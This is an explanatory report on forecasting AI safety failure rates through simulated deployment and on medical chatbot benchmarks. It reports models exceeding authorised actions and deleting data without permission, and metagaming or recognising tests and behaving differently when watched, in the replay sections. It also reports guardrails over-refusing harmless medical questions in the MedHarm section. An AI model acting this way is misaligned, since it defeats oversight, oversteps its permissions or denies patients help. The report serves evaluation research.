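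Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives a rate of 10, and replaying the older model's gives 15. The simulated environment halves the estimate, but the older model's messages raise it by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 1.33. Because the two errors can partly cancel, an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

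For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this mismatch. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. A hospital would risk the same kind of error if it tested a model without the system prompt or document search it will use with patients.

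Prefix error was smaller but could grow. In many categories, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been a better choice. They also warn that the method may not work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if a health chatbot gains the ability to read scans, its old conversations will contain no scans to test that ability on.

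Developers can measure environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a median error on this check of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The card also compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that any bias common to both cancels out. From this comparison, it forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer disallowed mental-health replies than GPT-5.5. The card uses a p-value threshold of 0.1 for significance and does not correct for testing many categories, so one or two of the reported changes could easily be due to chance.

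The same card shows how easily the fifth step can fail. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the previous release that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. Improving the method is sensible, but it makes earlier forecasts harder to check. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old version of the simulation running until the forecasts made with it have been scored.

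### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Replayed conversations should cause little evaluation awareness, since real people wrote them for their own reasons and they contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked this on GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They had a monitor search the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. A second monitor looked for *metagaming*, which OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, for example about whether a hidden grader will check the answer.

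| | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier could barely tell simulated use from real use, but it recognised almost every traditional test. It relied mainly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A medical test made of neatly written exam cases would probably be just as easy to recognise.

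The traditional tests in the comparison were coding tasks, mathematics problems and invented scenarios, and did not include the Challenging Prompts. OpenAI notes that many of its older tests also come from real conversations and don't have this problem. So the comparison shows an advantage only over tests that people or models write from scratch, and a set of difficult real conversations may have the same advantage. The 26.8% figure is also an average over 15 sets of scenarios. One set, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied more than half of the samples and had a rate of 44%. In eight of the others, the model never mentioned an alignment test.

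Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, but the monitors judged that this awareness had influenced the model's decisions far more often in the traditional alignment tests than in real or simulated use. Metagaming is also a concern outside tests, because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked may behave badly when it doesn't. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a manually checked sample of ChatGPT replies.

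The small remaining gap between real and simulated use may come from unexpected events in simulated tool use. According to a reply in the comments on a forum post also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models mention evaluations in simulated use when tools return errors or a file has changed unexpectedly, and awareness may be lower in simulations without simulated tools because they lack such surprises.

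### Conversations that use tools

Replay is harder when the model acts as well as talks. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

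To measure realism, the researchers showed a model the real continuation and the simulated one in random order and asked which was real. The simulated version passed as real 11.6% of the time with no extra material and 49.5% with all of it; random guessing would give 50%. They had refined the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so another judge might be better at telling the two apart. In the tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a newer model as the judge, simulated versions passed as real 42% of the time.

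OpenAI used the technique to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Monitoring of the company's internal use then showed increases of similar size. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an account by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a later OpenAI simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing a health chatbot that books appointments or reads patients' records would require similar simulated tools, and OpenAI's tests don't show how realistic those would be.

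### Replay with public conversations

Only the developer has the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could get useful forecasts from public ones. They used WildChat, which Sheahan and Carroll also used for their predictions. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, with users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing a model.

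Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because the graders for misaligned behaviour normally read the model's private reasoning as well as its answer, and companies don't usually release that reasoning. Both the paper and the companion post by Sheahan and Carroll measured how much this matters, and their figures differ because they cover different models.

| | Paper | Companion post |
|---|---|---|
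| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error on misaligned behaviour, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average error, grader doesn't see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Averages hide some large differences between categories. For concealed uncertainty, removing the reasoning made Sheahan and Carroll's error about three times larger, because an answer that sounds confident looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. Concealed uncertainty and fabricated facts are among the six categories connected with tool-based work, for which WildChat's forecasts were by far the least accurate. A medical tester would care about these two more than most other categories.

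Some results were better than the age of the data would suggest. Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although none of the original conversations could have contained it. Within a category, the models' ranking on WildChat agreed moderately with their ranking in real use (average rank correlation 0.57). However, about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. It is also unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since all its conversations were with ChatGPT.

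### What replay leaves out

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million would have about a 10% chance of including it. The limit is tighter for rare medical situations. If one message in a thousand describes an emergency, a sample of 200,000 contains about 200 emergencies. Even if the model handles all of them safely, by the rule of three its failure rate among emergencies could still be as high as 1.5%. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, which a medical tester could do by stratifying the sample.

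The candidate model also writes only one reply per conversation, and the older model wrote the earlier ones. If a patient mentions a tight chest, the older model may ask how long it has lasted, and the new model takes over after the patient has answered. The tester learns what the new model does with that answer but not whether it would have asked the question. Problems that build up over a model's own replies are hard to detect for the same reason. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But many of their categories, such as harassment, can be seen in a single reply, so this finding may not hold for medical conversations in which the advice depends on a series of questions.

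The sample was missing much of the real traffic. The researchers excluded conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. They also excluded users who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. The sample would therefore not include a conversation in which a patient uploads a blood-test result, or any conversation with a hospital's own chatbot that runs through the API. People with sensitive health questions may also be more likely to use temporary chats or refuse permission, so the sample may underrepresent them.

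Removing identifying details to protect privacy can also distort the results. OpenAI suspected that this had made some of GPT-5.5's replies seem to contain fabricated facts when they didn't, and the effect may have differed between models.

Another limit is that the same grader produces both the forecast and the "real" rate, so the reported error measures only how well the grader's two results agree. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 30 safe replies per 100,000. If the simulation has 4 real failures per 100,000, the forecast is 34. If the released model then has 8, the measured rate is 38. The forecast looks accurate to within a factor of about 1.1, although it missed half of the real failures. Most of the categories in the study had rates below 50 per 100,000, where a tiny false-positive rate could account for most of the flags. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had already validated,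 and they state that their rates come from a procedure that may be imperfect. OpenAI adds that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision.

Some graders also depend on the model's reasoning being honest and readable, which may not last. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

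OpenAI sells the models it tested, and it also chose the categories, wrote the graders, ran the simulations and judged the results. Registering the forecasts publicly makes flattering choices harder, and the company published results that count against its method. But outsiders can't repeat the main study without the private conversations. An independent group could still check part of it if the company let the group grade a random sample of replies under privacy controls.

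### Why difficult tests are still needed

Difficult or hostile tests are still needed because they find failures with far fewer prompts. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed reply to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, so 100 of them would yield about 21 failures. At the model's failure rate in real use, a tester would need about 33,000 random messages to find as many. A developer who wants to know whether a repair worked will therefore learn more from the difficult prompts.

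Traditional tests can also cover situations that have not happened yet. A new product has no past conversations to replay, and an attacker will look for weaknesses that ordinary users never encounter. OpenAI recommends simulation for the range of problems likely in ordinary use, and keeps traditional tests for rare but severe ones. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still reported results on difficult requests from real use and on attacks by human testers.

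A model can behave very differently in simulated use and in a deliberately difficult test. In simulated internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely took seriously unwanted actions. OpenAI later built a test, informed by an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it was authorised to do. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's rates reliably predicts its behaviour in the other setting. A tester of a medical chatbot would therefore need replayed conversations to estimate how often patients get bad advice, and a separate set of deliberately hard cases, such as a heart attack described as indigestion, to check how the chatbot responds when a mistake could be fatal.

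## Medical test sets graded by clinicians

Most of the evidence on medical accuracy, which OpenAI's replay experiments did not measure, comes from test sets. Researchers give a model a fixed list of medical questions and judge its answers against a clinical standard. Reported failure rates run from 0.2% to over 60%, largely because the tests use different questions and different definitions of failure. In some studies "graded by clinicians" means that doctors read every answer, but in most of the larger ones it means that doctors write the criteria and a second model applies them.

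### Questions from patients

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four free public chatbots in late 2024 on 222 common health questions from a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Doctors graded all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician in that field would write, and as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

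Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, with 21.6% of answers problematic and 5.0% unsafe. Llama had the most problematic answers (43.2%), and GPT-4o had the most unsafe ones (13.5%). Claude's 5.0% represents only 11 unsafe answers, so the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5% to 9%.

Omissions counted as failures, and the most frequent fault was not asking for information a doctor would need. When a parent asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o did not check that it was a penny and not a button battery, which doctors have to remove urgently. Between 18% and 22% of each chatbot's answers left out an important fact. Other answers contained dangerous advice, and several told parents to give water to young babies, which can kill them. An acceptable answer also had to be helpful, so a refusal would normally have counted as problematic.

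About 43 million patients in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. Draelos and colleagues multiply that number by the 5% rate to estimate more than two million unsafe answers a month. But they chose only questions that seek advice on diagnosis or treatment, because those carry the most risk, and divided them almost equally among internal medicine, children's health and women's health. If half of real health questions only ask for information, and a chatbot answers 1% of those unsafely, the overall rate would be 3%, or about 1.3 million answers a month. The true rate could also be higher than 5%, since real patients misspell words and leave things out, while every question in the test was correctly written.

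The protocol by Corbeil and colleagues, which they later renamed MedRiskEval, tests a model separately from the viewpoint of a patient, a clinician and a general user. For the patient set, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of five safety policies, a second model filtered out the weak ones, and the researchers reviewed the remaining 466. One question is whether to stop taking insulin when blood sugar is low. For clinicians and general users, the researchers used existing tests, including the ethics-based requests and jailbreaks mentioned in the first section.

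A model also graded the answers against the five policies. One policy forbids recommending specific dosages, so an answer that gave a parent the correct dose of paracetamol could lose marks. The patient score therefore measures how well a model follows a cautious policy on questions that GPT-4o generated to represent what patients ask. It is useful for comparing versions of a model, but it doesn't show how often patients get wrong advice.

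### Rubric scores

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each carry points. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the benchmark has 5,000 conversations in several languages and draws on the work of 262 physicians from 60 countries. The conversations, some with patients and others with clinicians, are realistic scenarios but not a random sample of what people ask.

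An invented rubric for a question about a baby's fever shows how the scoring works.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs emergency care | +8 |
| Asks how old the baby is | +5 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | +4 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Recommends giving water to a young baby | −8 |

The score is the points earned as a share of the 20 positive points. An answer that meets every positive criterion except the emergency warning gets 12/20, or 60%, and an answer that meets all four but also recommends water gets the same score. An answer that only gives the warning and asks the baby's age gets 65%. The scores are almost the same, although the first two answers could be fatal and the third is only incomplete. An average rubric score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of answers are dangerous, and calculating a failure rate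 requires the results for each criterion.

Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a physician thought to list it for that conversation. In their study, one chatbot suggested removing playdough from a child's ear with tweezers. It would lose no points for this advice under a rubric that didn't mention tweezers. The objection applies to every fixed list of errors, though a longer list catches more errors.

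PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, uses a stricter scoring rule. A model works through 100 cases in a simulated patient-records system and passes a case only if it passes all of that case's checkpoints. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, or about seven each. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would pass only about 70% of cases with seven checkpoints.

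OpenAI's successor test, HealthBench Professional, covers only clinicians' work, including consultations, documentation and research. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with 15,079 conversations written by physicians and kept 525 "high-signal" cases (about 3.5%), some of them adversarial. These cases are good for telling models apart, but they do not represent clinicians' everyday questions. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is adjusted for length, because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

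OpenAI released the test alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for health professionals in the United States. The company claims that GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built both the test and the model, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Even if the claim is right, a model can score higher on average and still give dangerous answers more often, as the fever example shows.

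### Severity weights and the worst of several answers

Rubrics can also account for how serious a mistake is. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark, which has 17 criteria for safety and 13 for effectiveness. It contains 2,069 invented scenarios from 26 hospital departments, aimed mainly at medical practice in China. Thirty-two specialists reviewed the scenarios and wrote the marking standards, and the model DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers. Some safety criteria are pass or fail, such as never giving codeine to a child. The others give partial credit, so an answer loses points for omissions.

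Each scenario i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight wᵢ from 1 to 5 for clinical risk. The total is

Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weights in this formula stand for how serious a situation is, not how often it occurs, so the result is not a deployment's failure rate, although the formulas look alike. A model could do badly on this test and rarely fail in ordinary use, or do well on it and fail often.

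The six models averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and their scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. MedGPT, a medical model, scored 91.2% for safety, while the other five averaged about 47%. Medlinker, which owns MedGPT, employs several of the lead researchers. DeepSeek-R1, which marked the answers, was also one of the six models tested and scored among the best of the general models.

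Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results also look odd. It scored 0.10 out of 1 for diagnosing common conditions and almost zero for spotting fatal drug interactions, although an older Claude had done best with the patients' questions. The tests differ in language and content, but scores this low may come from a technical problem such as cut-off answers. Results depend on instructions too. On a sample of 60 cases, a structured system prompt significantly raised DeepSeek-R1's safety score.

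Wang and colleagues also used a reliability measure from HealthBench called *worst-at-k*, the expected score of the worst of k answers to the same question. If a model answers a question ten times, and nine answers score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the average score is 0.82. Five of those answers picked at random have a 50% chance of including the bad one, so worst-at-5 is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Worst-at-10 is 0.1. A hospital where ten patients ask the same question should look at worst-at-10 as well as the average, because one of the patients will get the bad answer.

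On the 60 cases, MedGPT's score fell by about a third between one answer and the worst of ten. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to about 0.4, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 fell by about two thirds. Some of these drops could come from grading errors. If a perfectly consistent model gave answers that all deserved 0.9, and the grader wrongly gave one in twenty a score of 0.1, the measured score would fall from 0.86 for a single answer to about 0.58 for the worst of ten, also a drop of a third. Testers should have a doctor read the lowest-scoring answers before concluding that a model is unreliable.

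### Harm from advice to doctors

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to measure the harm that could follow if a doctor acted on a model's advice. They started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Physicians selected 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect privacy. They also made ten variants of each case by adding or changing facts that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 cases.

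The researchers had eight language models suggest both good and bad actions for each case, and merged the suggestions into a list of 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated every action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). An action counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. A grader model then compared each answer with the list. Because the list came from models' suggestions, it probably covers most of their mistakes, but a harmful suggestion that wasn't on the list would not count against a model.

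In tests run mostly in May and June 2026, the recent models and clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. All the models did worse on the variants, although the right advice had not changed.

The team also scored a response that recommended nothing at all, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, there was no single omission that all three physicians rated as severe. The worst model, at 24.6%, had severe errors in about two thirds as many cases as the response that recommended nothing, and the best system had them in about a twelfth as many.

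Requiring three physicians to agree lowers the number of severe errors counted, but the grader raises it, because it often marks an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might well add. Wu and colleagues say readers should not treat their figures as rates of harm in real care. In their randomised experiment with 101 doctors, AI help improved the doctors' plans, but the doctors often left out good suggestions from the model.

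The cases describe puzzling outpatient problems that a doctor has already judged worth a specialist's time. They don't cover emergencies, simple visits or patients writing for themselves. The effective sample is also smaller than 1,100, because answers to variants of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. Wu and colleagues put that correlation at 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the design effect is between 6 and 9.5, so the benchmark is about as informative as 116 to 183 independent cases.

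Testing through the product's own interface can also matter. For several commercial tools, the team typed the 100 original cases into the ordinary user interface and compared the scores with those from automated access. Manual scores were lower for every tool that had both, although the two sets of tests were run at different times.

### Dangerous requests and over-refusal

Another kind of test set contains requests for things that a model should not provide. MedHarm, the benchmark in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has 1,100 such requests in ten equal categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and drug-assisted sexual assault. Language models wrote the first drafts, and people with medical backgrounds filtered and rewrote them. About 40% of the requests use a professional excuse, such as a toxicology report. A GPT-5 model graded the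 answers, and experts checked a subset.

The main measure counts any unsafe medical content, even if the answer is partial or hedged. A stricter measure counts only concrete instructions that someone could follow.

| Model | Any unsafe content | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
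| Grok-4.3 | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

The three medical versions of Llama 3.1 range from 4.8% to 61.2%, so a buyer can infer very little from a medical label about how a model handles dangerous requests. Li and colleagues interpret the worst results as damage from medical training. That is plausible, but it holds only if the medical model was built on the aligned version of Llama, because the unaligned version had no safety training to undo.

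Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, did better than GPT-5.5, probably only because it refuses more readily and refusals score well on this test. Few people would conclude that it gives safer medical advice.

Making the categories equal in size also affects the totals. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of requests about chemical and biological weapons, and these answers made up about 83 of its roughly 96 failures. Its rate on the other nine categories together was only about 1.3%. Neither rate is very informative about a clinic's chatbot, which may never receive a request about weapons. The overdose and suicide categories are more relevant, because a patient in crisis might send something similar.

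Companies often add a *guardrail*, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. Li and colleagues tested four guardrails on the 1,100 harmful requests and on 1,000 harmless questions from medical licensing exams. Two of the paper's detection rates do not match its counts, so this table uses the counts.

| Guardrail | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
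|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% |

Most messages in ordinary medical use are harmless, so even a small percentage in the right-hand column means many harmless messages are blocked. If one message in 1,000 were a harmful request, then out of a million messages Llama Guard would block 986 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 74,000 harmless ones. OpenAI's filter would miss more than half of the harmful requests but block only about 2,000 harmless messages. Real patients' messages differ from exam questions, so a hospital would have to measure its own rate of wrongly blocked messages.

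Blocking also removes help. When Li and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe helpfulness fell from 96.2% to 1.3%. That score rewards answers that withhold the dangerous details and still offer sound guidance. A bare block message doesn't direct someone who asks about a lethal dose to the crisis line or poison centre they may need.

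Medical tests differ in how they score refusals. The harmfulness scale that Corbeil and colleagues used rewards a flat refusal, but Li and colleagues give an unexplained refusal only half marks for adequacy. Wu and colleagues' scoring would treat refusing to advise as doing nothing, which has the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Refusing is right when someone wants to poison a relative but can be dangerous when a doctor or patient needs advice, so no single scoring rule suits both cases.

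Corbeil and colleagues deal with this by measuring refusals of harmless requests separately. They used XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and the harmless half of a jailbreak test. On the jailbreak test, their final medical model's rate of answering harmless requests improved by nearly 16%. But these prompts are general, and a model that answers all the harmless ones might still refuse to explain a medicine dose.

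### Agreement between graders

Draelos and colleagues gave each question to only one doctor, so their study can't show how often two doctors would have disagreed. Other tests suggest that doctors would often have disagreed.

Wang and colleagues compared five oncologists' decisions on whether answers met 411 criteria. They measured agreement with *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the criteria that answers met and those they missed. If answers met half the criteria, a coin toss would score about 0.5. The oncologists scored 0.625 against one another on average, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.601 against them. The researchers conclude that the model approaches the consistency of a human expert. This is true mainly because the experts agreed so little with each other, so a grader can be as consistent as they were and still be wrong about many answers.

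Agreement was much higher in the study by Wu and colleagues, where the grader had the narrower task of deciding whether an answer addressed a listed action fully, partly or not at all. On 1,410 such decisions, physicians agreed with one another at a *kappa* of 0.784, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The grader's agreement with the physicians was 0.804. Replacing part of the grader with a Claude or Gemini model hardly changed this figure. This is good evidence that a model can find actions in a text when doctors have already decided which ones matter.

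The physicians who rated the actions for Wu and colleagues nearly always agreed on whether an action was right or wrong, but less often on how badly the patient could suffer. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement, but they count ratings as agreeing if they fall within three neighbouring points on the nine-point scale. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm from an omission. The disagreement about severity is why the unanimity rule affects the rate of severe errors so much.

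*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) combines 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies into a public dataset for testing model graders on open-ended clinical answers. Only 11 physicians gave those scores, so a grader that matches them may reflect the habits of a small group.

### Why the published rates differ

An audit of chatbots published in BMJ Open in April 2026 reported some of the most alarming figures. The auditors rated 124 of 250 answers (49.6%) as problematic and 49 (19.6%) as highly problematic. Among answers to open-ended questions, 32% were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions, which allow only a limited range of answers. These percentages are consistent with 40 of 125 answers to open-ended questions and 9 of 125 answers to closed questions.

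The even split between open and closed questions has a large effect on the total. The same chatbots would have had a highly problematic rate of about 12% if 80% of the questions had been closed, and 32% if all had been open. The rate in ordinary use may be higher than the audit's, because patients' questions tend to be open-ended, or lower, because the auditors wrote their prompts to invite error. The chatbots also dated from February 2025, so the audit gives no reliable rate for ordinary use today.

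The next table sets its results beside those of the other tests that report failure rates.

| Test | Inputs | Models | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | Advice questions from a search engine | Late 2024 | Below a physician's standard | 21.6–43.2% |
| Draelos and colleagues | The same | The same | Could harm a patient who acts on it | 5.0–13.5% |
| BMJ Open audit | Prompts that invite error | February 2025 | Problematic | 49.6% |
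| BMJ Open audit | The same | The same | Highly problematic | 19.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Doctors' questions to specialists | Mostly tested May–June 2026 | Potentially severe harm, including from omissions | 2.9–24.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Dangerous requests | 2024 to 2026 | Any unsafe content | 0.2–62.7% |

The severity threshold alone can change a rate several times over. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, 21.6% of Claude's answers were problematic and 5.0% were unsafe, a difference of more than a factor of four. In the BMJ Open audit, the rates at the two thresholds differ by a factor of 2.5. The gap between the 49.6% in BMJ Open and the 5.0% for Claude mostly reflects different definitions and different questions.

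Differences in grading also affect the rates in ways the table can't show. A doctor who reads a whole answer can notice dangers that nobody expected, but another doctor might grade the same answer differently. A model grading against a checklist is more consistent and can grade thousands of answers, but it misses dangers that aren't on the list and may mark an answer down for omitting something. Neither method is always stricter, so there is no standard factor for converting doctors' rates into checklist rates or the reverse.

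GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to MedHarm's requests about twenty times as often as GPT-5.3, so newer models may not do better on all these tests. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model age on ordinary patients' questions. The most direct way to measure that effect would be to ask current chatbots the 222 questions from 2024 and have doctors grade the old and new answers together, without knowing which were which.

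## Changing the patient's wording and putting people in the conversation

Most questions in the clinicians' test sets are complete and correctly spelled. Real patients make typing errors, repeat what a friend told them, write in Hindi or leave out the symptom that matters most. To measure how much this changes a model's advice, researchers keep the medical facts the same and either rewrite the patient's message or give the facts to a person who then talks to the model.

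### Typing errors, tone and gender

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of edit to patients' messages. They swapped or removed words that showed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or colourful, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, and changed all the text to lower or upper case. The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 Reddit health posts, all about conditions for which the patient's sex should not affect the advice. For each answer, they recorded whether the model told the patient to manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or use other clinical resources.

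The table shows how some of the edits affected advice about managing at home, averaged over four models. The figures are increases in percentage points compared with the unedited messages. The last column includes only errors where the model recommended less care than clinicians thought right.

| Edit | Changed advice | Errors that reduced care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
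| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, but this result is one of the harder ones to interpret. A small Llama model wrote the colourful versions, which were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so the model may have changed more than the tone. The typing errors and spaces were inserted by simple rules, which can't add a symptom. The typing errors are therefore cleaner evidence that surface features alone can change the advice, although they caused fewer harmful errors.

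When the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. In a separate test with another AI system playing the patient, the edits also reduced the models' accuracy in conversation. The four models (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) are now old, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current chatbots. Gourabathina's more general concern, she told MIT News, is that developers often train and test models on exam questions, and people then use them for very different tasks.

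### The patient's own voice

In a newer experiment, *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a Gemini model rewrite 1,000 entire medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial and work pressure, and a speaker who describes the illness through family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve small and medium-sized open models then answered the exam question for each version.

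All 12 models did best with the clinician's voice. On average they answered 63.5% of questions correctly in that voice, compared with 54.6% for the patient under pressure and 53.1% for the third voice. The other two voices led to an average of 26% more wrong answers than the clinician's. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." With the clinician's wording, "no hallucinations", eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. With the patient's sentence, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for causing visual hallucinations. The models apparently treated the mention of spirits as a symptom, even though the patient denied seeing them.

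Besides differing in voice, the patients' retellings were more than twice as long as the clinician's, and most added some relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap. In 84 cases, the Gemini model had by chance attached the original exam text to the retelling by the patient under pressure, so no original fact could be missing. Accuracy in those cases was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinician's voice. They conclude that the models are sensitive to these retellings, but do not claim that voice alone is the cause.

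They also tried to fix the problem by telling a model to ignore how the patient spoke, but this removed only 14% of the gap. The gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7 when the same model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary. However, the model sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting, so a company that adds this step to its chatbot should also check the summaries for symptoms the patient never mentioned.

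### Language and dialect

The patient's language can change a model's advice even when the model rates the symptoms as about equally severe. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a persistent headache with blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model rated the severity between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language. It recommended an emergency room in 30% of its English and Arabic answers but in none of its Japanese or Hindi answers.

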